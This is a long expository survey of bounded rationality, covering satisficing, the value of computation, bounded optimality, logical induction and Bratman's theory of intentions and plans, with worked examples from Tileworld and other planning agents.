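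Satisficing also doesn't require a complete ranking of options. Someone choosing a job may care about salary, climate and prestige without knowing how much of one she would give up for another. She can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets them all, without having to rank a well-paid job in a cold city against a prestigious one in a sunny city. If no job meets all her minimums, she can lower one or look for options she had not considered. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a large profit or ruin, at odds they couldn't calculate. They were reluctant to choose from the listed options and tried to invent safer ones.

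A satisficer can also save much effort. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ sequences of play. By looking only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he examined fewer than 100 sequences in each of two positions he tried.

Economists sometimes describe satisficing as ordinary optimising with search costs included. Simon accepted that if a person could measure those costs on the same scale as the benefits, there would be an optimal amount of searching. But his main point was that people generally don't know the costs and have no weights for comparing their aims.

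### What another hour of thought is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald took up the optimising version in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). They treated each step of thinking as an action with costs and benefits. In a simple form, the value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = E[max EU after c] − max EU now − cost(c)

where "max EU" is the expected utility of whichever option looks best and E is the average over the possible results of the computation. Suppose a woman rates her present job at 50 and a new one at 45. She thinks that an hour spent going through the new contract is equally likely to raise her rating of the new job to 60 or lower it to 30. In the first case she would take the new job, worth 60, and in the second she would keep the old one, worth 50. The average is 55, so the hour is worth 5 minus whatever it costs her. If the possible new ratings were 48 and 42, she would keep her present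 job either way, and the hour would be worth nothing.

This gives her a rule for when to stop investigating, which full-information accounts lack. But if she considers only one step at a time, she can stop too soon. Suppose she could look into the new job's pension and its holidays, and each is equally likely to raise or lower her rating of 45 by 4. Neither alone can bring the rating above 49, and her present job is rated 50, so neither seems worth investigating. Together they have a one in four chance of bringing it to 53, which is 3 better than her present job, so looking into both is worth 0.75 before subtracting for the time and effort involved. To notice this, she has to consider combinations of computations, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of computations available.

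### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. The house seller's falling price already earns her about 76, so calculating the best threshold would gain her less than 4. If the calculation costs more than that, she should skip it. But she can't know the exact gain until she has done the calculation. She could first estimate whether it is worth doing, but then she would have to decide how much effort to put into the estimate.

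John Conlisk described this regress in "Why Bounded Rationality?" (1996). An economist who adds the cost of solving a decision problem to the problem itself gets a second, usually harder problem. Adding the cost of solving the second produces a third, and so on. Wherever the economist stops, the model assumes that the agent solves the last problem at no cost.

In "How to Decide How to Decide How to..." (1991), Barton Lipman showed that under certain conditions a theorist can combine all the levels of deciding how to decide into a single well-defined problem. This answers the objection that optimising under limits is incoherent. It helps the agent less, because the combined problem includes every question about how to decide, and she still has to start with some method she hasn't evaluated.

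Doyle (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, studied agents that choose how, and how much, to reason. Time limits how rational such an agent can be, and its fixed habits of thought determine how well it does when it spends no time or attention. This suggests that an agent can stop the regress of reasoning about how to reason by letting habit take over at some level. A cook who wonders whether to check a recipe again usually just checks or doesn't, without deciding whether to think about it further. But the habit may be a poor one, and the agent can't assess it without deliberating again.

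### Choosing a program

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging the agent's program instead of each action or each stretch of deliberation. They distinguished four standards:

- Perfect rationality: always doing what maximises expected utility, with no delay for thought.
- Calculative rationality: eventually arriving at what would have been the best action when deliberation began.
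- Metalevel rationality: finding the best combination of deliberation and action for each decision.
- Bounded optimality: running the best program available for the machine.

A chess program can be calculatively rational and still lose every game on time. Metalevel rationality takes account of the clock but ignores the time spent choosing what to think about. A bounded-optimal program pays for everything it computes, including any thinking about how to think. Formally,

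l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that machine M can run

Here **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V(l, M, **E**) is the average utility of running l on M in them. The maximum covers only programs that M can run, so an agent doesn't fail the standard just because a faster machine could do better.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that reads addresses and sends each letter to a bin. It jams if the next letter arrives before it has dealt with the current one. Suppose it can read an address in three ways. The fast method takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and has 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and has 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the machine should use the medium method. If there is no deadline but each second subtracts 0.05 from the value, it should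 use the slow one, which is then worth 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and the machine gets just enough warning to act on the best answer so far, the values are as follows.

| Program | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium only | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Fast, then medium, then slow | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

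In the last program, the slow method never finishes in time. No program is best in all three cases, so calling an agent bounded-optimal means little without describing its environment.

The best program can still send a particular letter to the wrong bin. That choice is rational if catching the error would have required a check that slowed down every other letter, because leaving the check out was then the right design. If the check had taken little computation, a program that included it would have been better.

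For larger problems, nobody can identify the program that meets the definition. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2⁶⁷¹⁰⁸⁸⁶⁴ different programs, a number with more than 20 million digits. At least one of them would score best at tournament chess against human grandmasters, but Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which.

They avoid the regress because a designer can choose the program before the machine has to act. Designing it takes time too, but very little when spread over millions of letters. People have no designer, so those who apply the idea to people usually say that evolution or learning has done the optimising. This is plausible for tasks such as catching a ball, which people practise often and get quick feedback on. It is much less plausible for choosing a career or deciding whether to have a child, because most people face those choices too rarely to learn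 from them.

### Testing the idea on people

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned bounded optimality into a research method in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). The researcher describes the problem that some mental ability solves, and then specifies which procedures the mind could run and what they cost. The next steps are to find the procedure with the best balance of benefits and costs,

m* = argmax ( E[utility of the result of m] − E[cost of running m] )

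and to compare its predictions with what people do. If they don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions about the problem, the procedures or the costs, and tries again.

Some apparent mistakes may make sense once we account for the effort of thinking. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz applies this idea to a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 100 red balls and 200 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet £1,000 on red than on green, yet would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". No set of probabilities fits both preferences. Schwarz suggests that it might play a role that bets with known odds take less work to assess. But the saving in effort seems small, since the obvious assumption is that green and blue are equally likely.

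A researcher who can adjust the costs of thinking after seeing the results could use them to explain almost any choice. Better tests therefore specify the costs beforehand, or change them and see whether people change how they think.

Mark Ho and colleagues (2022), in "People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan", tested whether people leave out the right details when they plan. In the first experiment, about 160 people moved a dot through twelve mazes, each on an 11-by-11 grid with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers' model chose which obstacles to include in a simplified maze by scoring how well a plan made in it would work in the full one, minus a penalty for every obstacle included. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model included. Further experiments, which tested people's memory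 of the obstacles or hid them until people moved the mouse over them, also supported the model.

This is good evidence that people simplify in a way that suits the task, but weaker evidence that they choose the simplification by optimising. Seven obstacles give 2⁷ = 128 possible simplified mazes, and comparing them all takes much more work than planning once in the full maze. People must have some easier way of guessing which obstacles will matter.

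Fred Callaway and colleagues (2022), in "Rational Use of Cognitive Resources in Human Planning", studied how people spread their effort over possible plans. Participants chose a route through a diagram with hidden rewards. They could first click on locations to reveal the rewards there, which let the researchers follow their planning. The researchers calculated the best sequence of clicks, given the cost of planning, and compared it with familiar rules of thumb. One of these, best-first search, always explores the route that looks most promising so far. It was nearly optimal in some circumstances but not in others, and people adapted accordingly. The optimal model fitted their planning better than any single rule of thumb did, but people also departed from the model in systematic ways. The researchers suggested that people may have further limits that the model left out.

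This may be right, but a defender of the theory could say the same of almost any failed prediction. The claim that people adapt their planning to the task is safer, because it does not depend on unknown limits. Both experiments also used small, repeated tasks with a clear goal, where learning is most likely to produce good strategies.

### When the best answer is too hard to find

Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. For example, there are 181,440 possible round trips through ten cities, but about 6 × 10¹⁶ through twenty. In the general case, many models of rational thought require solving intractable problems. Defenders of these models often reply that people only behave as if they had solved them.

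Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2018) examined this reply in "Rational Analysis, Intractability, and the Prospects of 'As If'-Explanations". They considered five meanings of "as if" and concluded that none removes the difficulty. If a model correctly predicts people's answers in every case it covers, then people's mental processes produce those answers, and calling those processes a rule of thumb doesn't make an intractable problem tractable. If the rule of thumb gives different answers, the model is wrong about those cases.

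A theorist could instead claim only that people come close to the best answer. But for some intractable problems, even finding a guaranteed good approximation is intractable. The theorist could also limit the model to the cases people actually meet, which may be small or have a convenient structure. This is the most promising option, but the theorist then has to identify those cases and show that they are easier.

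Bounded optimality avoids part of the objection, because the best program for a machine is by definition one that the machine can run, but finding that program may still be intractable. Patricia Rich and colleagues (2020) argued in "How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation" that evolution faces the same problem, since finding a set of simple rules well adapted to an environment can also be intractable. Evolution and learning may therefore have produced good procedures but not the best ones. That would be enough to explain why people often choose sensibly, but it would not support using the optimum to predict exactly what they do.

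### Uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply

The woman deciding whether to read the contract needs to know how likely reading it is to change her mind. She may be just as unsure about the result of a calculation, but the standard laws of probability don't allow for that kind of doubt, because they assume logical omniscience, which means being certain of everything that follows from what one believes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with chess. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one player has a winning strategy or both can force a draw. Two logically omniscient players would know which is true, so if they cared only about winning, they would agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move.

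*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how the assumption arises. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". An agent who obeys the laws must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated it.

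In "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), Ian Hacking proposed that a person's probabilities need only respect the implications she knows about, so she can be unsure what the digit is. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle what probability she should give the digit before she works it out. One in ten seems right, but Hacking's proposal doesn't rule out 99 per cent.

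*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a rational agent should never accept a Dutch book, but notes that this standard is far too strict for limited reasoners. A bookmaker who has calculated a digit of π can take money from anyone who hasn't, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe.

Their replacement treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.1 is a price of 10 cents. Each day the reasoner announces prices, and a slow process proves a few more theorems. A trader exploits these prices if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader can exploit its prices with an efficiently computable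 strategy, meaning one whose computing time grows no faster than some power of the number of days.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. The program lists all efficient traders, adding one each day, and gives each a limited budget to cap its losses. It combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The possible gain on day n is at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, so the total over all days is at most $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no trader can.

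Many good habits of reasoning follow from this condition. The price of each sentence must eventually settle, because otherwise a trader could keep buying when it was low and selling when it was high. In the limit, the prices satisfy the laws of probability. The reasoner also learns to use patterns long before it can prove the individual cases. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the reasoner learns to give each digit a probability of about 10 per cent, since a trader could profit from any other lasting pattern of prices.

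All this concerns the long run. If someone replaces the reasoner's prices for the first million days with absurd ones, it still meets the criterion, because a trader can win only a limited amount in a million days. No program can calculate in general how long we must wait for a provable sentence's price to get close to $1. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price would always be above 99 cents, or above any other chosen price below $1. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price was still too low after the calculated day. One search or the other would always end, because the price of an unprovable sentence never approaches $1. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide provability for every sentence.

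Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their program uses resources inefficiently and does not decide what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The theory shows that someone can be uncertain about mathematics without being endlessly exploitable, which many philosophers had doubted, but a woman with an hour to spare can't use it to decide whether to trust her present guess about the answer to a calculation.

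### Learning which advice to follow

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the approach from beliefs to choices. In one of their examples, an agent can take 0.6 for certain or receive the value of a very distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, she should calculate the digit and then choose. If she can't calculate it, taking the 0.6 seems rational, and their theory is meant to explain why.

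Their agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational, in their sense, if it meets two conditions:

- Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and goes on rejecting it only if the rewards fall further and further short of its promises.

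Suppose each choice is between a bet on a distant digit of π and a sure payment x, which varies. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent must eventually estimate at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly less than ½. The bet pays ½ on average, so this hypothesis also passes its tests, and the agent must eventually estimate at least about ½. Since the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, it has to earn the larger of x and ½ on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by almost always taking the sure payment when x is above ½ and betting when x is below ½.

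The theory also covers choices that lead to a contradiction for a logically omniscient agent. Suppose one option pays ½, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that always picks the better option would know its choice in advance. If it knew it would take the first option, the second would be worth 1, so it would take the second. But if it knew it would take the second, that option would be worth 0, so it would take the first. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the contradiction because their agent learns from the rewards it receives. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of ½ is always accurate, so in the long run the agent almost always takes that option.

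They say that no theory could tell us how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, and that theirs is not meant to. Their agent may choose badly for a long time before it learns, and it aims only at the reward from the present choice, ignoring effects on later ones. The guarantees suit someone who makes thousands of similar choices, such as a trader or an insurer, but don't protect someone choosing a career once.

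### What counts as doing well

Most of these theories assume a fixed measure of success. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, because it defines the problem the designer must solve. That is reasonable for the mail sorter, because the postal service sets its goal, which is to put letters in the right bins. In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent receives a numerical reward after each choice.

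A person choosing between two jobs has no such number. She can estimate whether another hour of thought is likely to change her decision, but the formula subtracts the cost of that hour from the expected gain, so she must already know how much she values each job and her time. If she is still working out whether she cares more about money or interesting work, she can't use the formula to decide how long to spend on that question.

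Appealing to evolution makes the problem worse. Natural selection favours ways of thinking that led to more surviving offspring in past environments, but a person can reasonably want other things. A habit of mind could be nearly optimal by that measure and still serve her aims badly.

Simon assumes less, because a satisficer can keep several aims without weighing them against each other, though she still has to know what they are and what would satisfy each. Simon also noted that experience can change an agent's values, since an organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese", but he left this out of his formal model. Doyle goes further and allows an agent to revise any of its beliefs, desires and intentions as it reasons. If the agent evaluates a change to its desires by its current desires, it will tend to reject changes that it would later be glad of. If it uses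 the desires it would have afterwards, it could justify almost any change.

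## Intentions and plans as a third kind of attitude

Working out the value of every further minute of thought takes time, and people usually avoid this by making up their minds. A woman who decides on Monday to take Friday's nine o'clock train to a job interview doesn't reconsider on Tuesday. She buys a ticket and turns down an invitation to lunch on Friday. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that beliefs and desires alone can't account for this behaviour. He added intentions, which are commitments to future actions. A plan, in his sense, is a set of intentions in which some serve others, as buying the ticket serves going to the interview.

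Intentions have to meet conditions that desires do not. The woman can want both the interview and the lunch while knowing that she can't have both, but she would be irrational to intend both. Bratman held that a person's plans should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, so that she could carry them all out if her beliefs were true. Intentions also last longer than many desires. On a wet Thursday night she may not feel like going anywhere, but she still sets her alarm. Making a plan saves her thought only if she doesn't reopen the question whenever her mood changes.

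Plans are also partial. As Pollock notes in *Planning Agents*, someone may plan to do something this afternoon but hardly ever at 3:07:13. Small differences in timing seldom matter, and a loose schedule is less likely to clash with what comes up later. Some details also depend on facts that aren't known yet. A person crossing a kitchen to make coffee doesn't plan each step in advance, because the cat may run in front of her.

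But the woman has to fill in the important details in time, a requirement Bratman called means-end coherence. If she still doesn't know on Friday morning how to get to the station, she will miss her train. Because of this requirement, a partial plan gives her a specific problem to solve. She only has to work out how to reach the station by nine, instead of what would be best out of everything she could do on Friday. When she makes other plans, she can also assume that she will be away.

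### The parts of a planning agent

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent. Most planning programs of the time were designed on the assumption that nothing would change while they planned. The paper points out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely events are to undermine its starting assumptions.

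Their agent stores its beliefs, its desires and the plans it has adopted. It also has a plan library, a stock of recipes for producing various results under various conditions. Having a recipe in the library does not commit the agent to using it, just as knowing how to make an omelette does not commit anyone to cooking one.

Suppose the agent has adopted a plan to read a certain book today. The means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in the plan, such as borrowing the book from the library or buying it. The opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the agent's surroundings, including options that serve none of its existing plans. It might propose going to a newly announced lecture or leaving a burning building.

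Each proposal then goes through a compatibility filter, which removes options that conflict with existing plans. If the agent plans to spend all its cash on lunch, the filter rules out buying the book with cash but allows buying it with a card. In the deliberation process, the agent weighs the remaining options and adds the chosen one to its plans, which restricts the options in the next round.

The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. It could, for example, compare only times and places, and reject any option that overlaps with something the agent already plans to do. Such a filter will sometimes let through an option that conflicts with a plan, or block one that does not.

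An agent that planned to read and never considered conflicting options would keep reading even if the building caught fire. The design therefore includes an override mechanism, a set of conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway. If an option meets one of these conditions, the agent suspends the conflicting part of its plan and deliberates about which to choose. It may still keep the plan.

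Later researchers named the design IRMA, short for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. It belongs to a family of programs with separate beliefs, desires and intentions, which computer scientists call BDI architectures. Pollock identifies PRS, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987, as the first one implemented. PRS starts carrying out partial plans and fills in the details as it goes. Pollock's own program, OSCAR, has the same general structure.

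### When a second look pays

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override mechanism with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a faulty display, expecting to find a burnt-out picture tube, and takes a replacement along. If the only problem is that the contrast is turned down, Rosie should drop its plan and turn the contrast up. But suppose the old tube can be repaired, and Rosie concludes after a long comparison that repairing it is slightly better than replacing it. Rosie has then made the better choice about the tube, but it would have done better overall to fit the new one and move on to the next job.

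Rosie can also go wrong by failing to reconsider. Suppose a spare tube of a slightly better type is lying beside the display, and Rosie ignores it and fits the one it brought. That is a mistake if comparing the two would have been quick, but not if the comparison would have delayed more important work.

Suppose that at each step the agent meets an option that conflicts with its plan. Reconsidering the plan lowers the agent's utility by 1, and with probability p it leads to a change that raises utility by 6. The average net gain from reconsidering is therefore 6p − 1, so it is worthwhile only if p is greater than 1/6. In the table, p is 0.1, and the agent can also use a quick check, which lowers utility by 0.1, to find out when to reconsider.

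| Policy | Calculation | Average gain per step |
|---|---|---|
| Never reconsider | 0 | 0 |
| Always reconsider | 0.1 × 6 − 1 | −0.4 |
| Use a perfectly reliable check | 0.1 × (6 − 1) − 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Use a check that catches 80% of gains, with false alarms in 10% of other cases | 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Use a check that catches every gain, with false alarms in 50% of other cases | 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 | −0.05 |

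A quick check can therefore make reconsidering worthwhile when it would otherwise lose value. But Bratman and colleagues argue that no design can guarantee a perfect check, and that a perfect check would, oddly, make deliberation unnecessary. If Rosie deliberated only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, it could simply make the change. In the example, this would avoid a loss of 1 from deliberating in a tenth of the steps and raise the average gain from 0.4 to 0.5.

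Any realistic override mechanism must therefore balance wasted deliberation against missed opportunities. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever a cheaper repair is possible, although this will sometimes waste time. A less sensitive mechanism would waste less time but miss more savings.

### Bold and cautious robots in Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing The Tileworld*, built a simulation for testing such policies. A robot moves around a grid containing obstacles, tiles and holes. Each hole covers one or more squares and has a score, which the robot earns by pushing a tile into each of the hole's squares. New holes appear while the robot works, so it has to choose between pursuing them and continuing with its current target.

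Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), describes the robot's two methods of deliberating. The simpler one is to pick the hole with the highest score. The other is to pick the hole with the highest "likely value":

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + 2·dist(h, t₁) + … + 2·dist(h, tₙ))

Here dist(a, h) is the distance from the robot to the hole, and t₁ to tₙ are the tiles needed to fill it. Suppose a two-square hole is worth 6 points and is four steps away, with tiles one and three steps from the hole. Its likely value is 6/(4 + 2 + 6) = 0.5. A one-square hole worth 4 points that is two steps away, with a tile one step from the hole, has a likely value of 4/(2 + 2) = 1. The robot would choose the first hole by score but the second by likely value.

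Once the robot has a target, it considers a new hole only if its score exceeds the target's by more than some number v. A bold robot has a high v and usually sticks to its plan, while a cautious one has a low v and often reconsiders. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best policy to depend on the environment. They also noted that filtering options before deliberation may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple, because it would save little effort.

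In "Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents" (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a variant of Tileworld to compare robots that reconsidered at different intervals. The most cautious robot reconsidered at every tick, the boldest reconsidered only after it had finished with its current target, and others reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Bold robots did better when the world changed slowly, because they spent no time on needless deliberation, and cautious robots did best when it changed very fast. This fits the calculation above, because faster change makes it more likely that a better option has appeared. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.3, always reconsidering gains 0.8 per step instead of losing 0.4.

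These results are good evidence against the idea that one level of commitment is best in every environment. They are weaker evidence about how committed a person should be to a career or a marriage, because the robot has one goal, a known score for every hole and thousands of chances to learn from its mistakes. A timer is also a crude way to decide when to reconsider. A robot heading for a 5-point hole has no reason to stop for a 1-point hole because ten ticks have passed, but it should consider a 50-point hole immediately.

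### What should reopen a decision

Comparing scores works in Tileworld because the robot's goal is to score points. Cariani looks for a rule that would also work for other tasks. One candidate is to reconsider whenever a new option is much more desirable overall than the current plan. But an agent that used this rule would save almost no effort, because most of deliberation is working out how desirable options are overall.

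Martijn Schut and colleagues instead proposed that a Tileworld robot estimate whether deliberating is worthwhile. In one version, the robot divides its average distance from all the squares on the board by the number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. It reconsiders unless the result is greater than its distance from its target. For example, if the average distance is 10 and five holes have appeared, the result is 2, so a robot four steps from its target reconsiders. With only two new holes, the result is 5 and the robot carries on. Cariani objects that this test ignores how much the holes are worth. He also doubts that it counts as reasoning about reasoning, because the robot only makes a simple check of its surroundings.

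Cariani's own rule uses such simple checks openly. An option's overall desirability depends on several features, and an agent often knows some of them at almost no cost. The agent should reconsider if a new option is much better than the current plan in at least one of these known respects:

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ measures one feature, such as price or travelling time, and τᵢ is the threshold for that feature. In one of Cariani's examples, someone has booked a trip to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a concert near home. The concert involves much less travel, so under this rule she would have reason to reconsider, without first having to work out whether a hotel refund would make the change worthwhile. The rule compares the concert only with her plan for that evening, since both are answers to the question of what to do then.

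The rule takes little effort to apply, but it can miss an option that is moderately better in every respect. Suppose there are five features, each with a threshold of 3. A new option better by 2 on every feature never triggers reconsideration, although it may be better by 10 in total. An option better by 4 on one feature and worse by 20 on another does trigger it. Cariani accepts that any override must sometimes fail to predict the result of deliberation.

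A more serious problem is that the features people can check easily may not be the ones that matter most. A woman who has accepted a job can quickly see that another job pays more, but not whether she would like the people there. Under Cariani's rule, she would reconsider her decision over pay more often than over colleagues. Cariani thinks the rule should leave out features the agent doesn't know, since investigating them would undo the benefit of having a plan. This is reasonable for small decisions, but for large ones an agent may need a separate policy of occasionally investigating what she can't see at a glance. Cariani calls for simulations to compare his rule with its rivals.

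### Plans that improve but are never optimal

Bratman and his co-authors did not specify how an agent should compare plans when deliberating. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock argues that the agent can't just choose the plan with the highest expected value. He first shows why an agent has to choose plans instead of single actions. Suppose someone has to deliver a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a truck built to carry one ton. Each delivery is worth 10, each trip costs 1, and carrying both loads at once does an average of 5 in damage to the truck. A trip with one metal is worth 9, and a trip with both is worth 20 − 1 − 5 = 14. If she chose the best single action, she would overload the truck, even though a plan to make two trips is worth 18.

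Comparing plans raises another problem. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to the first is worth 10 and to the second 8, and recharging its battery afterwards is worth another 5. Delivering to the second office and then recharging is worth 13, which is better than only delivering to the first. Delivering to the first and then recharging is worth 15, which is better still. Since the robot can always add another errand, almost every plan has a better competitor. If it were rational to adopt only a plan with no better competitor, the robot could hardly ever rationally adopt one.

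If the robot had a plan for everything it will ever do, in every possible situation, there would be no errands to add. Pollock thinks no realistic agent could construct such a plan. He describes a table with 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, which earns $100 if it succeeds. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time, and each block has a 50% chance of being greasy. The agent has 300 chances to push a button, and between pushes it can pay $1 to see which blocks are left.

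People quickly see that they should push each button once and never pay to look. The first push of any button gains an average of 0.55 × 100 − 2 = 53 dollars. A block that is still there after a push must be greasy, so pushing its button again gains an average of only 8 dollars. Yet a complete plan would need an instruction for each of more than 10⁷⁴⁴ possible states of information. None of the decision-theoretic planning programs Pollock had surveyed could solve the problem.

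His alternative, which he calls locally global planning, starts from the agent's master plan. This combines all the plans she has adopted but not yet carried out. She judges any change C to her master plan M by the difference it makes:

MEV(C, M) = EV(M with the change C) − EV(M)

Making the change is rational if this "marginal expected value" is positive. For the robot that plans to deliver to the first office, adding the battery charge gains 5 and switching offices loses 2. A change can also replace several plans at once. Someone who planned to carry the gold and silver together gains 4 by dropping that plan and adopting the two separate trips.

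Pollock's agent therefore adopts any plan that is better than doing nothing, but only provisionally. Unlike a satisficer, she keeps replacing good plans with better ones, and her master plan is never finished.

This depends on being able to improve part of a master plan without reworking the rest. Pollock assumes that the value of two plans together is normally the sum of their separate values, and that an agent can find the exceptions with a manageable amount of reasoning. This is plausible for buying stamps and phoning a friend, but less so for taking a demanding job and having a child, which compete for the same time and energy.

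Someone who thinks agents should optimise can accept much of this and say that the agent should choose the best of the options she has in mind. Pollock's rule by itself would let her make a change worth 1 when she also has one worth 10 in mind, although he adds that the better of two plans is the one that contributes more. A larger gap is that the rule does not take into account the time and effort of looking for improvements. An agent has to act on the best plan she has found when the time comes, but the rule does not specify how much of the time before then she should spend looking. Bratman's filter is meant to limit that search, so the two theories complement each other.

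### Whether beliefs and desires are enough

A theory of planning would not need a third kind of attitude if intentions consisted of beliefs and desires. In "The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything" (2013), Neil Sinhababu argued that a person intends something when she desires it and has a suitable belief about how to bring it about. He claimed that such pairs can even explain why forming an intention settles a question and disposes us to stop deliberating.

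On Monday, the woman with the interview comes to believe that the train is her best way of getting a job she strongly wants. She also dislikes going over old decisions and believes that her ticket is not refundable. These beliefs and desires would explain, without any further state of commitment, why she doesn't ask herself on Tuesday whether to go.

Cases in which someone has no preference between options are harder to explain this way. Suppose two equally good trains leave at the same time from different stations, and the woman picks one. Before picking, she wanted to take each train equally and had the same beliefs about how to catch each. Afterwards, she looks up the way to one station and ignores the other. A defender of Sinhababu's view can say that picking a train gave her a new belief that she will take it, or a new desire to stick to her choice. This may be true, but the new belief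 or desire then has to last, rule out conflicting options and direct her search for means, as Bratman says an intention does.

Cariani thinks that whether intentions consist of beliefs and desires hardly matters to someone designing an agent. Even if they do, they have a different role from ordinary desires, and that is enough reason to give them a separate place in the design. This is a good defence of the architecture, but it does not show that intentions are a separate kind of mental state. Bratman's argument about limited agents establishes only that something must play the role of intentions.

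### Plans and strategies

A strategy in game theory looks much like a plan. It specifies what a player will do at every point in the game where she might have to move, including points that her own earlier moves rule out. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, argues that, for an ideal agent, plans are simply strategies. She doesn't need partial plans, because she can fill in every detail without effort. She doesn't need to reconsider, because she has already decided how to respond to anything she might learn. Nor does she need to filter her options, because comparing them takes her no effort.

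Roy thinks that plans help to create the decision problem for a limited agent. His example is a couple choosing between a concert and a football match. A game theorist would draw a small tree with two options for each person. But either person could also stay at home or visit a relative, and there are countless ways of going to a concert, such as by tram in a red shirt or by bicycle in a blue one. The couple's plan to go out together rules out staying at home. It also lets them treat all the ways of going to the concert as one option until they need to choose one.

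Roy calls any procedure that turns one set of options into another a deliberative strategy. He suggests judging these strategies by their results, so that if two produce equally simple problems, the one that leads to better choices is better. The agent uses plans to prepare the options and expected utility theory to make the final choice. As Roy acknowledges, this approach seems to require the agent to start with the full set of options, which may be too large for her to represent. He suggests that the narrowing may happen unconsciously, or that a strategy could start with a few options and add more. The second suggestion is more promising, since an unconscious process also has limited resources.

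### Whether a decision creates a reason

Critics of Bratman's theory worry that it lets people create reasons out of nothing. Suppose a man foolishly decides to drive home along a slow road when he could take a fast one. If his intention gave him a reason to take the slow road, he could make a bad choice reasonable just by making it. Bratman saw this danger and held that intentions provide "framework reasons", which affect which options a person should consider, rather than adding weight to one side of a decision.

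The effort of thinking helps to explain this. Suppose the slow road is worth 8 and the fast road 10, and the man would lose 3 by stopping to compare them. Once he has decided on the slow road, he does better to carry on, because comparing would lose him 3 and gain him only 2. Choosing the slow road was still a mistake, and his decision has not made that road any better.

The demand for means-end coherence doesn't give him a reason to take the slow road either. If he intends to take it and knows that he must turn left to do so, but doesn't intend to turn left, he is incoherent. He can become coherent either by intending to turn left or by giving up his plan. John Broome and others read such demands as ruling out a combination of attitudes without favouring either way of avoiding it.

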